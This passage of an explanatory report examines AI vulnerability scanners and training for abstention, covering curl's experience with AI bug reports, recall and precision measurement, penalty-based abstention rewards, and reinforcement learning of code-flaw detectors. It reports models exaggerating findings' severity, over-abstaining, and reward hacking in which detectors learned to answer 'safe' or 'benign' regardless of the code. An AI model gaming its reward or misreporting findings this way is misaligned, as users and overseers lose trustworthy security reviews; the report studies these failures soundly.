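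| | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The November scan's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug counts. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high-quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, whereas they usually made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is due to curl having recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

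Only one of the 45 findings was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. In the May scan, the three findings in the last column described limits that curl's documentation already states. The model had interpreted the code correctly in those cases but reported intended behaviour as a problem.

In his October talk, Stenberg said that assessing each reported issue takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer. He also quoted an example from the vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000.

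The May scan also appears to have missed a lot. It found one vulnerability in curl, which had published 188 by then. By Stenberg's release figures, the project had published another 49 by mid-October, including that one. Mythos may not have missed all of the other 48, since some may have entered the code after the scan and the team may have fixed others just before it. But it would be surprising if most of them entered the code after the scan.

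Mythos reported finding no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, and it listed the code for HTTP/2, a common web protocol, among the parts it had covered. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find a memory-safety flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/2 uploads, one of the most serious in years. If the flaw was already there in May, Mythos missed it in code it had listed as covered. Such a list is useful, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the code was checked.

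Stenberg wrote in May that the scan "correctly found no problems" in curl's most heavily tested parts, but nobody could have known that the null result was correct.

### How typical curl is

curl is an unusually well-tested project, so the remaining flaws are probably harder to find than in most software. It also attracted more bad reports than its peers. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty ended show that report volume rose sharply at curl but stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails.

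*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, which covered proposed code changes rather than vulnerability reports. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes they receive are low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

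The survey groups "low quality or AI-generated" changes together, so it can't show how many of the AI-generated ones were bad, and its numbers are people's impressions. curl had problems with vulnerability reports rather than pull requests, the reverse of what the survey would suggest. Stenberg attributes this to the more than 200 automatic checks that curl runs on each pull request before a person has to look at it. No comparable set of checks exists for a written claim that some code is insecure.

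### Why recall is hard to measure

Calculating recall exactly requires knowing every vulnerability in the code. Suppose a project has 40 vulnerabilities, 10 of them known, and a model reports 6 of the known ones and 4 of the others. A benchmark based on the known vulnerabilities would give the model 60% recall, although it found only 25% of the total. The benchmark might also count the 4 new discoveries as false alarms.

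*SWE-Test* (2026) objects to recall because a fixed list of known flaws is a biased sample of an unknown total. Each list reflects how people found the flaws on it. At Airbnb, for instance, problems with access permissions were so common among the recorded vulnerabilities that the researchers had to adjust the sample. A model's recall on such a list is weak evidence of how well it finds the kinds of flaw that the company's testers tend to overlook.

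Known vulnerabilities may also be in a model's training data, along with their fixes. *SWE-Test* cites an analysis of InterCode-CTF, an older set of hacking puzzles, in which a frontier model showed signs of knowing the solution about 14% of the time. Researchers can reduce the problem by using private code, as at Airbnb, or recent code. Of the 24 current projects in the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, 21 used versions newer than the models' stated training cut-off, but nobody knows how many flaws those versions contain, so recall can't be calculated for them. The 265 known vulnerabilities do allow a recall figure, but they came from public datasets that the models may have seen.

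*DREA* (2026) tests an agent on 100 patched pairs of Python code. It argues that memorisation can't explain its results, because the agent beat simpler set-ups built on the same model. This is good evidence that the agent's method helps, but weaker evidence that memorisation didn't raise the scores, since every set-up could have benefited from the same memorised flaws.

Precision also depends on how a test treats findings that don't match the recorded flaw. *DREA* counts a real but different flaw in the repaired code as a false alarm. Li, Jiang and colleagues used a similar rule on their known vulnerabilities, counting a finding in an affected file as false if it did not match the recorded flaw. Codex's precision was 46% under that rule and 80% on the current projects, where the grader judged each finding on its merits. Claude Code's precision was 31% under the rule and 21% on the current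 projects, so the rule is not the only difference between the two tests. Simecek and colleagues do not judge unmatched findings or report precision.

*SWE-Test* proposes a way to test models without a complete list of a program's vulnerabilities. It gives the model a branch in a real program and asks for an input that makes the program take that branch. Running the program checks the answer, and some of the inputs may also trigger real bugs. The test measures a skill that matters for finding vulnerabilities, but it cannot show what share of them a model would report, or whether it would report nothing when there are none.

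### Whether models now invent, exaggerate or stay silent

The best models now seem to invent entirely false flaws only rarely. Complaints in 2025 were mainly about fabricated functions and crashes, but by November 2026 only one of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings was completely wrong. People who report bugs may still be using weaker models, and a careless reporter can produce nonsense even with a good one. Stenberg nevertheless described the rate of worthless reports as low in his October talk.

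Misreading was the main cause of false alarms for models such as Sonnet 4.6. Four in five of its findings on current projects were wrong, which would heavily burden anyone using it without a further check. GPT-5.4 had the opposite balance, with only one in five findings wrong but 38% of the known flaws missed.

The visible fault in Anthropic's most capable models is that they exaggerate their findings. Stenberg describes current AI as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview support this, though less strongly. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be that serious. The curl team was much harsher. It knows what curl's documentation promises and how people use the program, and it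 has to deal with the consequences of each vulnerability it accepts.

Missed bugs are probably a bigger problem than false alarms for most current models. Even when tested on flaws that people had already found, the agents at Airbnb missed about a third or more, and the small models in *HoF-Bench* missed most of the flaws in C. Maintainers notice exaggerated reports immediately because they have to answer them, but they may not learn about a missed bug for years.

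How developers label a case like curl's will affect what a model learns. If the only labels are "vulnerability" and "no vulnerability", 36 of OSS-Scanner's findings count as false alarms, and training against them could teach the model not to report real bugs. A separate label for "a real bug that no attacker can use" would let developers correct the model for calling such a bug a vulnerability while still rewarding it for finding the bug.

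## How a model is taught to say it does not know

Research on teaching models to abstain has mostly used questions with short factual or mathematical answers, because a program can check them. It has produced a simple rule that uses the points a model earns in training to set how confident it should be before answering. For security review, the rule needs another term to account for the harm of not reporting a real vulnerability.

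### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame such guesses partly on scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average however small the chance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The nine include SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code changes pass a project's tests.

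Reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring as its reward. Developers also compare models by benchmark results, and a model that expresses uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical one that guesses.

### The penalty rule

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then earns on average

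*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 80% with a penalty of 4 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. The rule works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

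Researchers write the rule in several ways. Some fix the penalty for an error and vary the reward for abstaining. If success earns 1, abstaining earns *c* and an error earns 0, the threshold is *c*. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold *t* in each benchmark question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is the same rule solved for the penalty.

### When silence also has a cost

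Suppose a reviewing model suspects a particular vulnerability and has to report it or stay silent. A report earns 1 point if the vulnerability is real and loses *L* if it is not. Silence earns nothing if there was no vulnerability, but loses *M* if there was one. Reporting earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average and silence earns −*Mp*, so reporting is better when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L* + *M*).

With *L* fixed at 4, the threshold falls quickly as missed bugs become more expensive:

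| Cost of a missed bug (*M*) | Report when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 35 | 10% |

A reward copied from question answering sets *M* to zero, which would teach a model to withhold a vulnerability it considers 75% likely, however much damage the flaw could do. At *M* = 15, the model should report any vulnerability it considers more than 20% likely, and four in five of the findings just above that threshold will be false alarms.

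This rule still scores every kind of silence the same. A developer could teach a model to distinguish a null result from an abstention by scoring them separately. Suppose a correct null result earns 1 point, a null result on vulnerable code loses *M*, and "I can't tell" earns 0. Abstaining is best when the probability that the code is vulnerable is between 1/(1 + *M*) and *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 4 and *M* = 15, the model should report a vulnerability above 80%, return a null result below about 6%, and abstain in between. That range is very wide, and someone has to follow up each abstention, so abstaining should probably lose points too. If it loses 1 point, the range shrinks to between 12.5% and 60%.

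The developer chooses the threshold by setting these penalties, but the recall lost at that threshold depends on how well the model distinguishes real vulnerabilities from harmless code. Suppose two calibrated models examine the same 100 suspicious places in a program, 40 of which are real vulnerabilities, and one model is much better at telling which ones are real.

| | Good discrimination | Poor discrimination |
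|---|---|---|
| Places given 90% confidence | 40, of which 36 are real | 10, of which 9 are real |
| Confidence in the other places | about 7% (4 of 60 are real) | about 34% (31 of 90 are real) |
| Recall at a threshold of 80% | 90% | 23% |
| Recall at a threshold of 20% | 90% | 100%, with 60 false alarms |

At the 80% threshold, both models have a precision of 90%, so a user who saw only their findings would think they were equally good. But the second model missed 31 of the 40 vulnerabilities, and raising the penalty for false alarms cannot fix this.

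### What happens when models train with a penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with the reward of 1, 0 and −*L* and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. Their first experiment used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out who is a knight from what five to seven islanders say about one another. They trained several copies of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same 80,000 puzzles with different penalties.

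Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained. It solved about 84% of the puzzles and got nearly all the rest wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. Roughly two-thirds of the abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers, and a third replaced right ones. The models with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, without being told which puzzles were hard.

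A second experiment used competition mathematics and a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The threshold column below is calculated from the penalty rule.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

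A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one point. The last increase, from 5 to 10, reduced wrong answers by 2.5 points and right answers by 19. If vulnerability detection behaves similarly, a mild penalty could remove many false alarms while losing few real findings, but a severe one would mostly suppress real findings.

Telling a model about the penalty, without training it, had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. Yet no model abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. On a mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was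 the safest answer and then gave a wrong number. On graduate-level science questions, the penalty did make some models abstain more, and GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

A prompt had a larger effect in one test on code. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) had models audit backtests, which simulate a trading strategy on past data, and included 48 flawed items and 48 clean ones. When the prompt allowed that the code might be clean, a DeepSeek model's false-alarm rate on code fell from 20.8% to zero, and its recall stayed at 100%. The model could evidently already tell these flaws from clean code, but its threshold for reporting a flaw was too low. Real vulnerabilities are harder to find, so the same prompt might well reduce recall there.

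### Why training can end in constant abstention

In the puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 points per error ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns 0 points. A better strategy was possible, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even if it had lost 20 points for each error.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can get stuck abstaining. Reinforcement learning compares the results of different attempts at the same task. Once a model abstains nearly every time, it makes too few real attempts for training to find the ones that would succeed, and the training updates shrink towards zero. A model that never abstains can get stuck in the same way.

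They reproduced the problem in a simulated maze. An agent could earn 1 point by finding the goal, or less by going to a safe square that was easy to reach. When the safe square was worth 0.1 points, the agent stopped going there. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, the agent went there every time and stopped solving mazes.

Their alternative, GracefulRL, does not maximise the average reward. It maximises

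(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log P(no error),

where "no error" covers both success and abstention, and a higher *c* makes the model more cautious. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so a model that has almost stopped succeeding at a task gets a strong push to try again. If the model's skill is fixed, the best policy under this formula is to attempt every task whose chance of success is at least *c*, and to keep attempting some of the others.

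On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a small model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and its right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The test made this easier because the model could solve at most 21% of the problems to begin with, so most abstentions were bound to be justified. At most two-thirds of the answers it still gave were right, although *c* was 0.8.

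Arora and colleagues also trained an agent to play Minesweeper, which is closer to an agent's work on code because each move affects what the agent can learn next. Here abstaining meant avoiding the mines without finishing the board. With *c* at 0.5, errors fell from 17.0% to 6.0% and successes rose from 67.4% to 77.4%. They suspect that caution kept the agent in positions from which it could still finish. Training again collapsed when they used a standard method with the same reward for abstaining.

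Customers differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed bugs, so a review product would benefit from a model with adjustable caution. Arora and colleagues trained a single model for mathematics at five levels of caution, set by a sentence in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues had tried a similar method with their own reward, but changing the penalty stated in the prompt shifted the abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with a 34-point difference between separately trained models.

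Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point to another obstacle. In their reward, a stricter threshold lowers the score of every attempted answer by the same amount. If every sampled response to a question attempts an answer, the differences between the scores stay the same, so the model learns nothing from the stricter threshold.

### Using the model's own success rate

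One way to strengthen the signal is to adjust it according to how often the model gets each question right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, have the model respond to every training question eight times and score the responses 1, 0 or −1. They calculate *p*, the share of attempted answers that were right, and add 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for each abstention. Each abstention therefore gains 0.6 if one attempt in five was right and loses 0.6 if four in five were. Nobody has to label questions as too hard in advance.

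TIAR strengthens the signal but does not move the threshold. The adjustment is positive when *p* is below 50% and negative when it is above, the same threshold that the scores of 1, 0 and −1 already set. A developer who wanted another threshold could replace the adjustment with *L* − (1 + *L*)*p*, but the paper did not test this.

The evidence for TIAR is weak. On *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, TIAR beat the unadjusted reward on only 17 of 31 question sets, and each result comes from a single training run on 656 questions.

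### Leaving the decision to a separate component

A developer can also train the model only to answer well and have a separate component decide which answers to release. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on factual questions. Both had to answer the same share of questions, because a model can look more reliable just by answering fewer.

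TruthRL trains models with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Of the questions that the trained models declined, the original models would have got 84% wrong. A simple filter chose which questions to decline just as well, without any training. It had the original model answer each question several times and withheld the answers if they disagreed in meaning. Of the questions the filter declined, the original model would have got 85% wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, but only because training had also improved the models' answers.

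Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter afterwards. At the same answer rate, the best version's error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. The difference is small, but the filter is also easier to adjust. Its threshold can be changed at any time, while retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often the models answered.

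Some evidence favours direct training over a separate filter. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one that had learned to state its confidence, and whose answers were withheld when that confidence fell below the threshold. The directly trained models earned more reward whenever wrong answers were penalised, especially when the penalty was high. Arora and colleagues also got better results than this kind of baseline. Their tests used mathematics and stated confidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues used factual questions and other measures of confidence, so the best choice may depend on the task and on how well the filter measures confidence.

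*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes the security test closest to code review, which used a separate model. The model was a classifier trained at the security company CrowdStrike to sort alerts from Windows computers into malicious and benign. Dismissing an alert as benign resembles reporting no vulnerability, because a mistake means missing a real attack.

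The classifier reasons in writing before it gives its verdict. By the time it produces the word "benign", its reasoning has usually reached that conclusion, so the probability it assigns to the word is close to 100% whether or not the verdict is right. To get a usable confidence estimate, the researchers trained a second model, called a calibrator. They had the classifier judge each training alert four times and marked each verdict as correct or incorrect. The calibrator learned to predict that mark from the alert, the reasoning and the verdict.

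Analysts were willing to close alerts automatically if 98% of the closed ones were truly benign. The researchers set the threshold to meet this target on one set of alerts and then tested the system on alerts from the following week:

| Classifier | Calibrator | Benign alerts closed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 0% | none closed |
| Trained | Untrained | 0% | none closed |
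| Untrained | Trained | 39.2% | 88.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 64.8% | 90.8% |

The untrained calibrator gave almost every verdict a confidence near 73%, so no threshold could pick out the reliable ones. Training the classifier did not help until the calibrator was trained too.

The last column shows that nearly one in ten of the alerts the full system closed was malicious, when the target was one in fifty. The threshold was right when the developers set it but became too lenient within weeks. A simpler classifier that gave its verdict without reasoning kept its precision at 98.3%, though it closed only 21.8% of the benign alerts. Some of the full system's apparent advantage therefore came from accepting more errors.

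### Models that abstain too much

Early methods taught models to abstain by training them on examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) identified the training questions that seemed to be beyond a model's knowledge and trained the model to express uncertainty about them. The labels reflect what the model knew before this training, so if it later becomes able to answer a question, the example still trains it to decline.

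Pan and colleagues describe a preference-trained model that abstained too often. For questions that the model had failed, the training data ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the trained model was 69.6% accurate, while models trained in other ways scored 87% or more. It abstained on most of the unanswerable questions, but also on many it could have answered.

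R-Tuning had a related problem. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, models trained this way got 29% of their attempted answers wrong, while the original models with a filter got 24% wrong at the same answer rate. Either the training taught the models to decline the wrong questions, or it made their answers worse.

Something similar can happen when a model checks findings about code. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), OpenAI's Codex judged claims about defects, some raised by other reviewers and some planted by the researchers. It declined to give a verdict on 62.7% of the claims. It correctly rejected all 24 planted false claims, but confirmed none of the six real defects used as a check. That sample is very small, and the six came from only three distinct claims. Even so, a test needs to include real defects, because this checker would have looked perfect on the false claims alone.

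A reward for honest confidence can also make a model abstain too often. Under such a reward, a wrong answer given with zero confidence counts as perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some of these rewards led models to abstain because an abstention was reliably scored as wrong, so they could earn the calibration points by stating zero confidence. Abstentions generally rose as accuracy fell. Other reward functions in the same study removed this incentive.

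Learned abstention may also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model failed on every unanswerable question. A review tool that relies on trained abstention should therefore tell the model in the prompt that it can abstain.

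Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also interfere with teaching it to abstain. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models lost much of their general ability if they learned to refuse dangerous requests before they learned to abstain, but mostly kept it if they learned in the opposite order.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

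Training that improves a model's reasoning has often made it worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises and similar problems. They found that reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it focused on.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the earlier results. It compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that had not had reasoning training. The reasoning models had a much larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They also reasoned at length about questions that lacked necessary information, when it would have been better to stop once they had identified what was missing. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved their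 abstention.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models recognised unsolvable problems, although they still answered them. This is consistent with the usual reward, which gives a model no incentive to abstain. Reasoning itself does not seem to prevent abstention, because Reinforced Hesitation and GracefulRL both taught it to models that reason at length.

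Code-review agents rely heavily on reasoning, so the same weakness could affect them. An agent that cannot find a function's callers might invent a plausible caller and report a vulnerability, or assume the callers are safe and return a null result.

### Whether abstention carries over to code review

None of these studies trained a model to abstain and then tested how well it finds vulnerabilities.

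| Study | Trained on | Also tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Logic puzzles, mathematics, medical questions | A second set of medical questions |
| Arora and colleagues | Mazes, mathematics, Minesweeper | General questions in AbstentionBench |
| Pan and colleagues | Factual questions | General questions in AbstentionBench |
| Terven and colleagues | Trivia questions | A second set of factual questions |
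| Khanna and colleagues | Security alerts | Alerts from the following week |

Arora and colleagues say they did not test coding agents. The nearest work on code is *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which withheld a model's proposed code changes when the model's confidence was low. One of its datasets concerns vulnerabilities, but the model was revising code rather than looking for flaws.

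There is some evidence that abstention can transfer between subjects. The model that Arora and colleagues trained on mathematics also abstained more appropriately on questions about history, medicine and geography. It scored 0.68 at the most cautious setting, compared with 0.59 for a general-purpose model of the same size. The score combines how many abstentions were justified with how many unanswerable questions the model identified. Some of these questions lacked necessary information, much like a function shown without its callers.

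Confidence seems to transfer less well. Terven and colleagues trained a component to choose which answers to trivia questions to release. On similar questions, it released 31% of the answers, up from 20% for a simple filter, and the share of wrong ones fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of factual questions, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored lower than a system that always abstained. Trivia has much less in common with source code than with other short factual questions. Even within code, a threshold set on JavaScript might not suit C, where the models in *HoF-Bench* missed far more bugs.

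The training data are also harder to get right for real code. Every question in these experiments had a known answer or a known reason why it had none. In real code, a model may report a vulnerability that nobody has recorded, and a reward based on recorded vulnerabilities would penalise that correct report. With a penalty of 4, a few such errors could teach the model to withhold correct findings.

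The biggest difference is that a null result, unlike an abstention, should earn credit only after a real search. The studies above reward abstaining when a question is too hard, so they show how to teach a model to say "I can't tell" but not how to teach it to report a trustworthy null result. A direct test would train a model on vulnerable and repaired functions, some with their callers and some without, then check whether it abstains mainly when the callers are missing and still reports the vulnerabilities when the callers are included.

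## Why training can push a detector towards "no vulnerability"

A model can answer "no vulnerability" without understanding the code, but a correct finding has to name the right flaw. If training rewards both answers equally, the model may learn to favor the easier one. The most direct evidence comes from small models trained to detect vulnerabilities, some of which learned to report too little and others to flag nearly everything.

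### Why "safe" is the easier answer

*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues) gives the example of a Linux function that sets the brightness of a keyboard's backlight. The function takes a lock, changes the brightness, releases the lock and schedules the rest of the work for later. If someone unplugs the keyboard in the meantime, the scheduled work may use memory that the system has already freed. To report this, a model has to notice that the lock no longer protects anything by the time the work runs. A model that saw the lock and looked no further would answer "safe", which is wrong for this version of the function but would earn full credit on the repaired one.

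The effect on the reporting threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, and that when the code is vulnerable, the model's report names the correct flaw 35% of the time. If the chance that the code is vulnerable is *p*, a report earns 0.35*p* on average and "safe" earns 1 − *p*. Reporting is better only when

*p* > 1 / (1 + 0.35) ≈ 0.74.

Under the abstention rule, the developer sets the threshold by choosing a penalty. Here, the model learns not to report flaws it considers 70% likely, even though nobody chose to penalise false alarms.

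Suppose the model has a chance *q* of naming the right flaw, and a correct answer on vulnerable code earns *w* times the reward of a correct answer on safe code. The threshold then becomes 1/(1 + *wq*).

| Chance of naming the right flaw | Threshold with equal rewards | Threshold with triple reward on vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 77% |
| 35% | 74% | 49% |
| 70% | 59% | 32% |
| 90% | 53% | 27% |

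Deducting as many points for a wrong answer as a right one would have earned leaves these thresholds unchanged.

Training sets for this task are often half vulnerable and half sound, so a model that can't yet tell the two apart should be about 50% confident that any given function is vulnerable. Its best policy is to call every function safe if the confidence threshold for reporting a flaw is 74%, but to report a flaw in every function if the threshold is 49%. A moderate change in the reward can thus move a weak model from one extreme to the other without improving its skill.

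Reinforcement learning can add to the problem, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. If a model finds a flaw in 5% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group will miss it 66% of the time. On a sound function, a model that answers "safe" half the time will almost always get a mix of right and wrong attempts. The model therefore learns from sound code to say "safe" more often, but learns nothing from much of the vulnerable code.

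Developers could remove the asymmetry by rewarding only the yes-or-no label, but then a model would earn credit for lucky guesses. Li, Yu and colleagues ran Flawfinder, a scanner that looks for risky function names, on 984 vulnerable functions. It flagged 204 of them but identified the actual cause in only 16.

### How VULPO avoided the collapse

For *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues collected 19,700 C and C++ functions, half vulnerable and half repaired. For each function, they included surrounding code, such as the functions it calls and the data types it uses. They split the data by date so that the model trained on older flaws and was tested on newer ones.

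The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate analyses by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, after a third model had removed the incorrect ones. They stopped after one pass through these examples because further passes made the model's answers less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer good attempts to build on. They then had the model analyse each function eight times. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the attempts using the official description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions, which closely matched their own.

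In an early experiment that mainly rewarded the correct yes-or-no label, the model's recall reached 45%, slightly below the 47% it achieved through imitation alone. When the reward instead required the correct type of flaw, the model ended up calling every sample safe, according to the 2026 revision of the paper. The worked example leads to the same outcome for a model that rarely names the right flaw.

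The researchers then changed the reward. A correct verdict earned 0.6 points and a wrong one lost 0.6. The model could earn up to 0.2 more for pointing to the right lines and up to another 0.2 for a good explanation. On repaired code, it earned these extra points by identifying the protection that the fix had added and explaining what that protection prevented. A correct "safe" verdict was therefore worth 0.6 points on its own and up to 1 point with good support. If the reasoning contradicted the verdict, the answer received the lowest score on every measure.

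Two weights then adjusted the total. One increased both rewards and penalties on vulnerable functions. The other gave up to about three times the normal weight to functions the model rarely got right, and no weight to functions it always got right.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, tested these parts separately. It gives accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Since half of the test functions are vulnerable, the recall and false-alarm rates follow from those two scores:

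| Training | Recall | Repaired functions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 22% |
| Imitation only | 47% | 30% |
| Graded rewards | 52% | 33% |
| Graded rewards, extra weight on hard functions | 50% | 29% |
| Graded rewards, extra weight on vulnerable functions | 67% | 36% |
| Both weights, no graded rewards | 70% | 34% |
| Graded rewards and both weights | 76% | 39% |

The extra weight on vulnerable functions reduced missed bugs the most. Added to the graded rewards, it raised recall by about 16 points and false alarms by only 3, so the model must have become better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Adding graded rewards to the two weights raised recall by 6 points and false alarms by 5, which looks more like a lower reporting threshold. Graded rewards may still have improved the explanations, which these figures do not measure.

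The weight needs tuning because the model missed many vulnerabilities when it was too low, and false alarms rose sharply when it was too high. The best value depends on how inclined the model is to report a vulnerability before training, so a developer can't simply copy it from another model.

The trained model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model without this training, which found 70% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 32% of the repaired functions. Both would be unpleasant to use on ordinary code, where sound functions greatly outnumber vulnerable ones, because they would raise so many false alarms.

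### What the patched pairs show

The first version of *VULPO* also tested the model on 31 patched pairs from 2025. The model judged each function eight times, giving 248 paired results:

| Result on the pair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 16% | 30% |
| Reported the flaw in both | 10% | 29% |
| Missed the flaw in both | 55% | 26% |
| Reported it only in the repaired version | 19% | 15% |

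Training nearly doubled the share of pairs that the model got right. It also nearly tripled the share in which the model reported the flaw in both versions, so some of the new detections came with a false alarm on the other version.

The revision's results change in the same direction but start from a much higher rate of misses. With training, the share of pairs in which the model reported no flaw in either version fell from 87.6% to 65.8%, and the share in which it reported a flaw in both rose from 1.2% to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, which rose from 11.2% to 28.8% of the total, the model judged either both versions correctly or both incorrectly.

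If the model reports a flaw other than the recorded one, the judge counts a miss on the vulnerable version and a correct answer on the repaired version. Some misses may therefore be reports of real flaws that nobody had recorded.

This rule makes sense for patched code, which may contain other vulnerabilities, but it leaves many false alarms without a penalty. A model could list several doubtful flaws for every function and not be penalized, as long as it left out the one that the patch had fixed. The 39% false-alarm rate would not include any of them. A developer who wanted trustworthy null results would also need sound code that people had checked for any kind of flaw.

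The reward for explaining why code is safe has a similar limit. When a function has been patched, the judge can check whether the model mentions the protection that the patch added. Most sound code never had a known flaw, so there is no particular fix to check for.

### A second model that learned to say "benign"

Nie and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained VulnLLM-R, a 7-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, keeping only examples in which the larger model had reached the right verdict. When they then tried reinforcement learning, the model missed far more bugs, though they do not say how many more. They left reinforcement learning out of the final version.

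Their reward had four levels. The model earned the most for correctly reporting a vulnerability and its type, less for getting only the presence of a vulnerability right, still less for a wrong answer, and the least for an answer in the wrong format. They suspect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. Answering "benign" was much easier than identifying a flaw and its type, and when all of the model's attempts at a function failed, training did not correct it.

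The choice of training examples probably made this worse. Nie and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they used only functions that the two larger models had failed to judge correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model would seldom identify the flaws in such functions, so few of its attempts would have earned the top reward. Li, Yu and colleagues also emphasised hard functions, but kept the easier ones and gave vulnerable code extra weight.

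Selecting functions on which strong models disagree with the label also tends to collect wrong labels. Nie and colleagues found a wrong label in the PrimeVul dataset for a function that reserves memory for an image. PrimeVul treats the later version as fixed, but that version only partly repaired the original flaw and introduced another vulnerability. A model that reported a flaw in the later version would be right, but a reward based on the label would train it not to report one.

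### What preference training added

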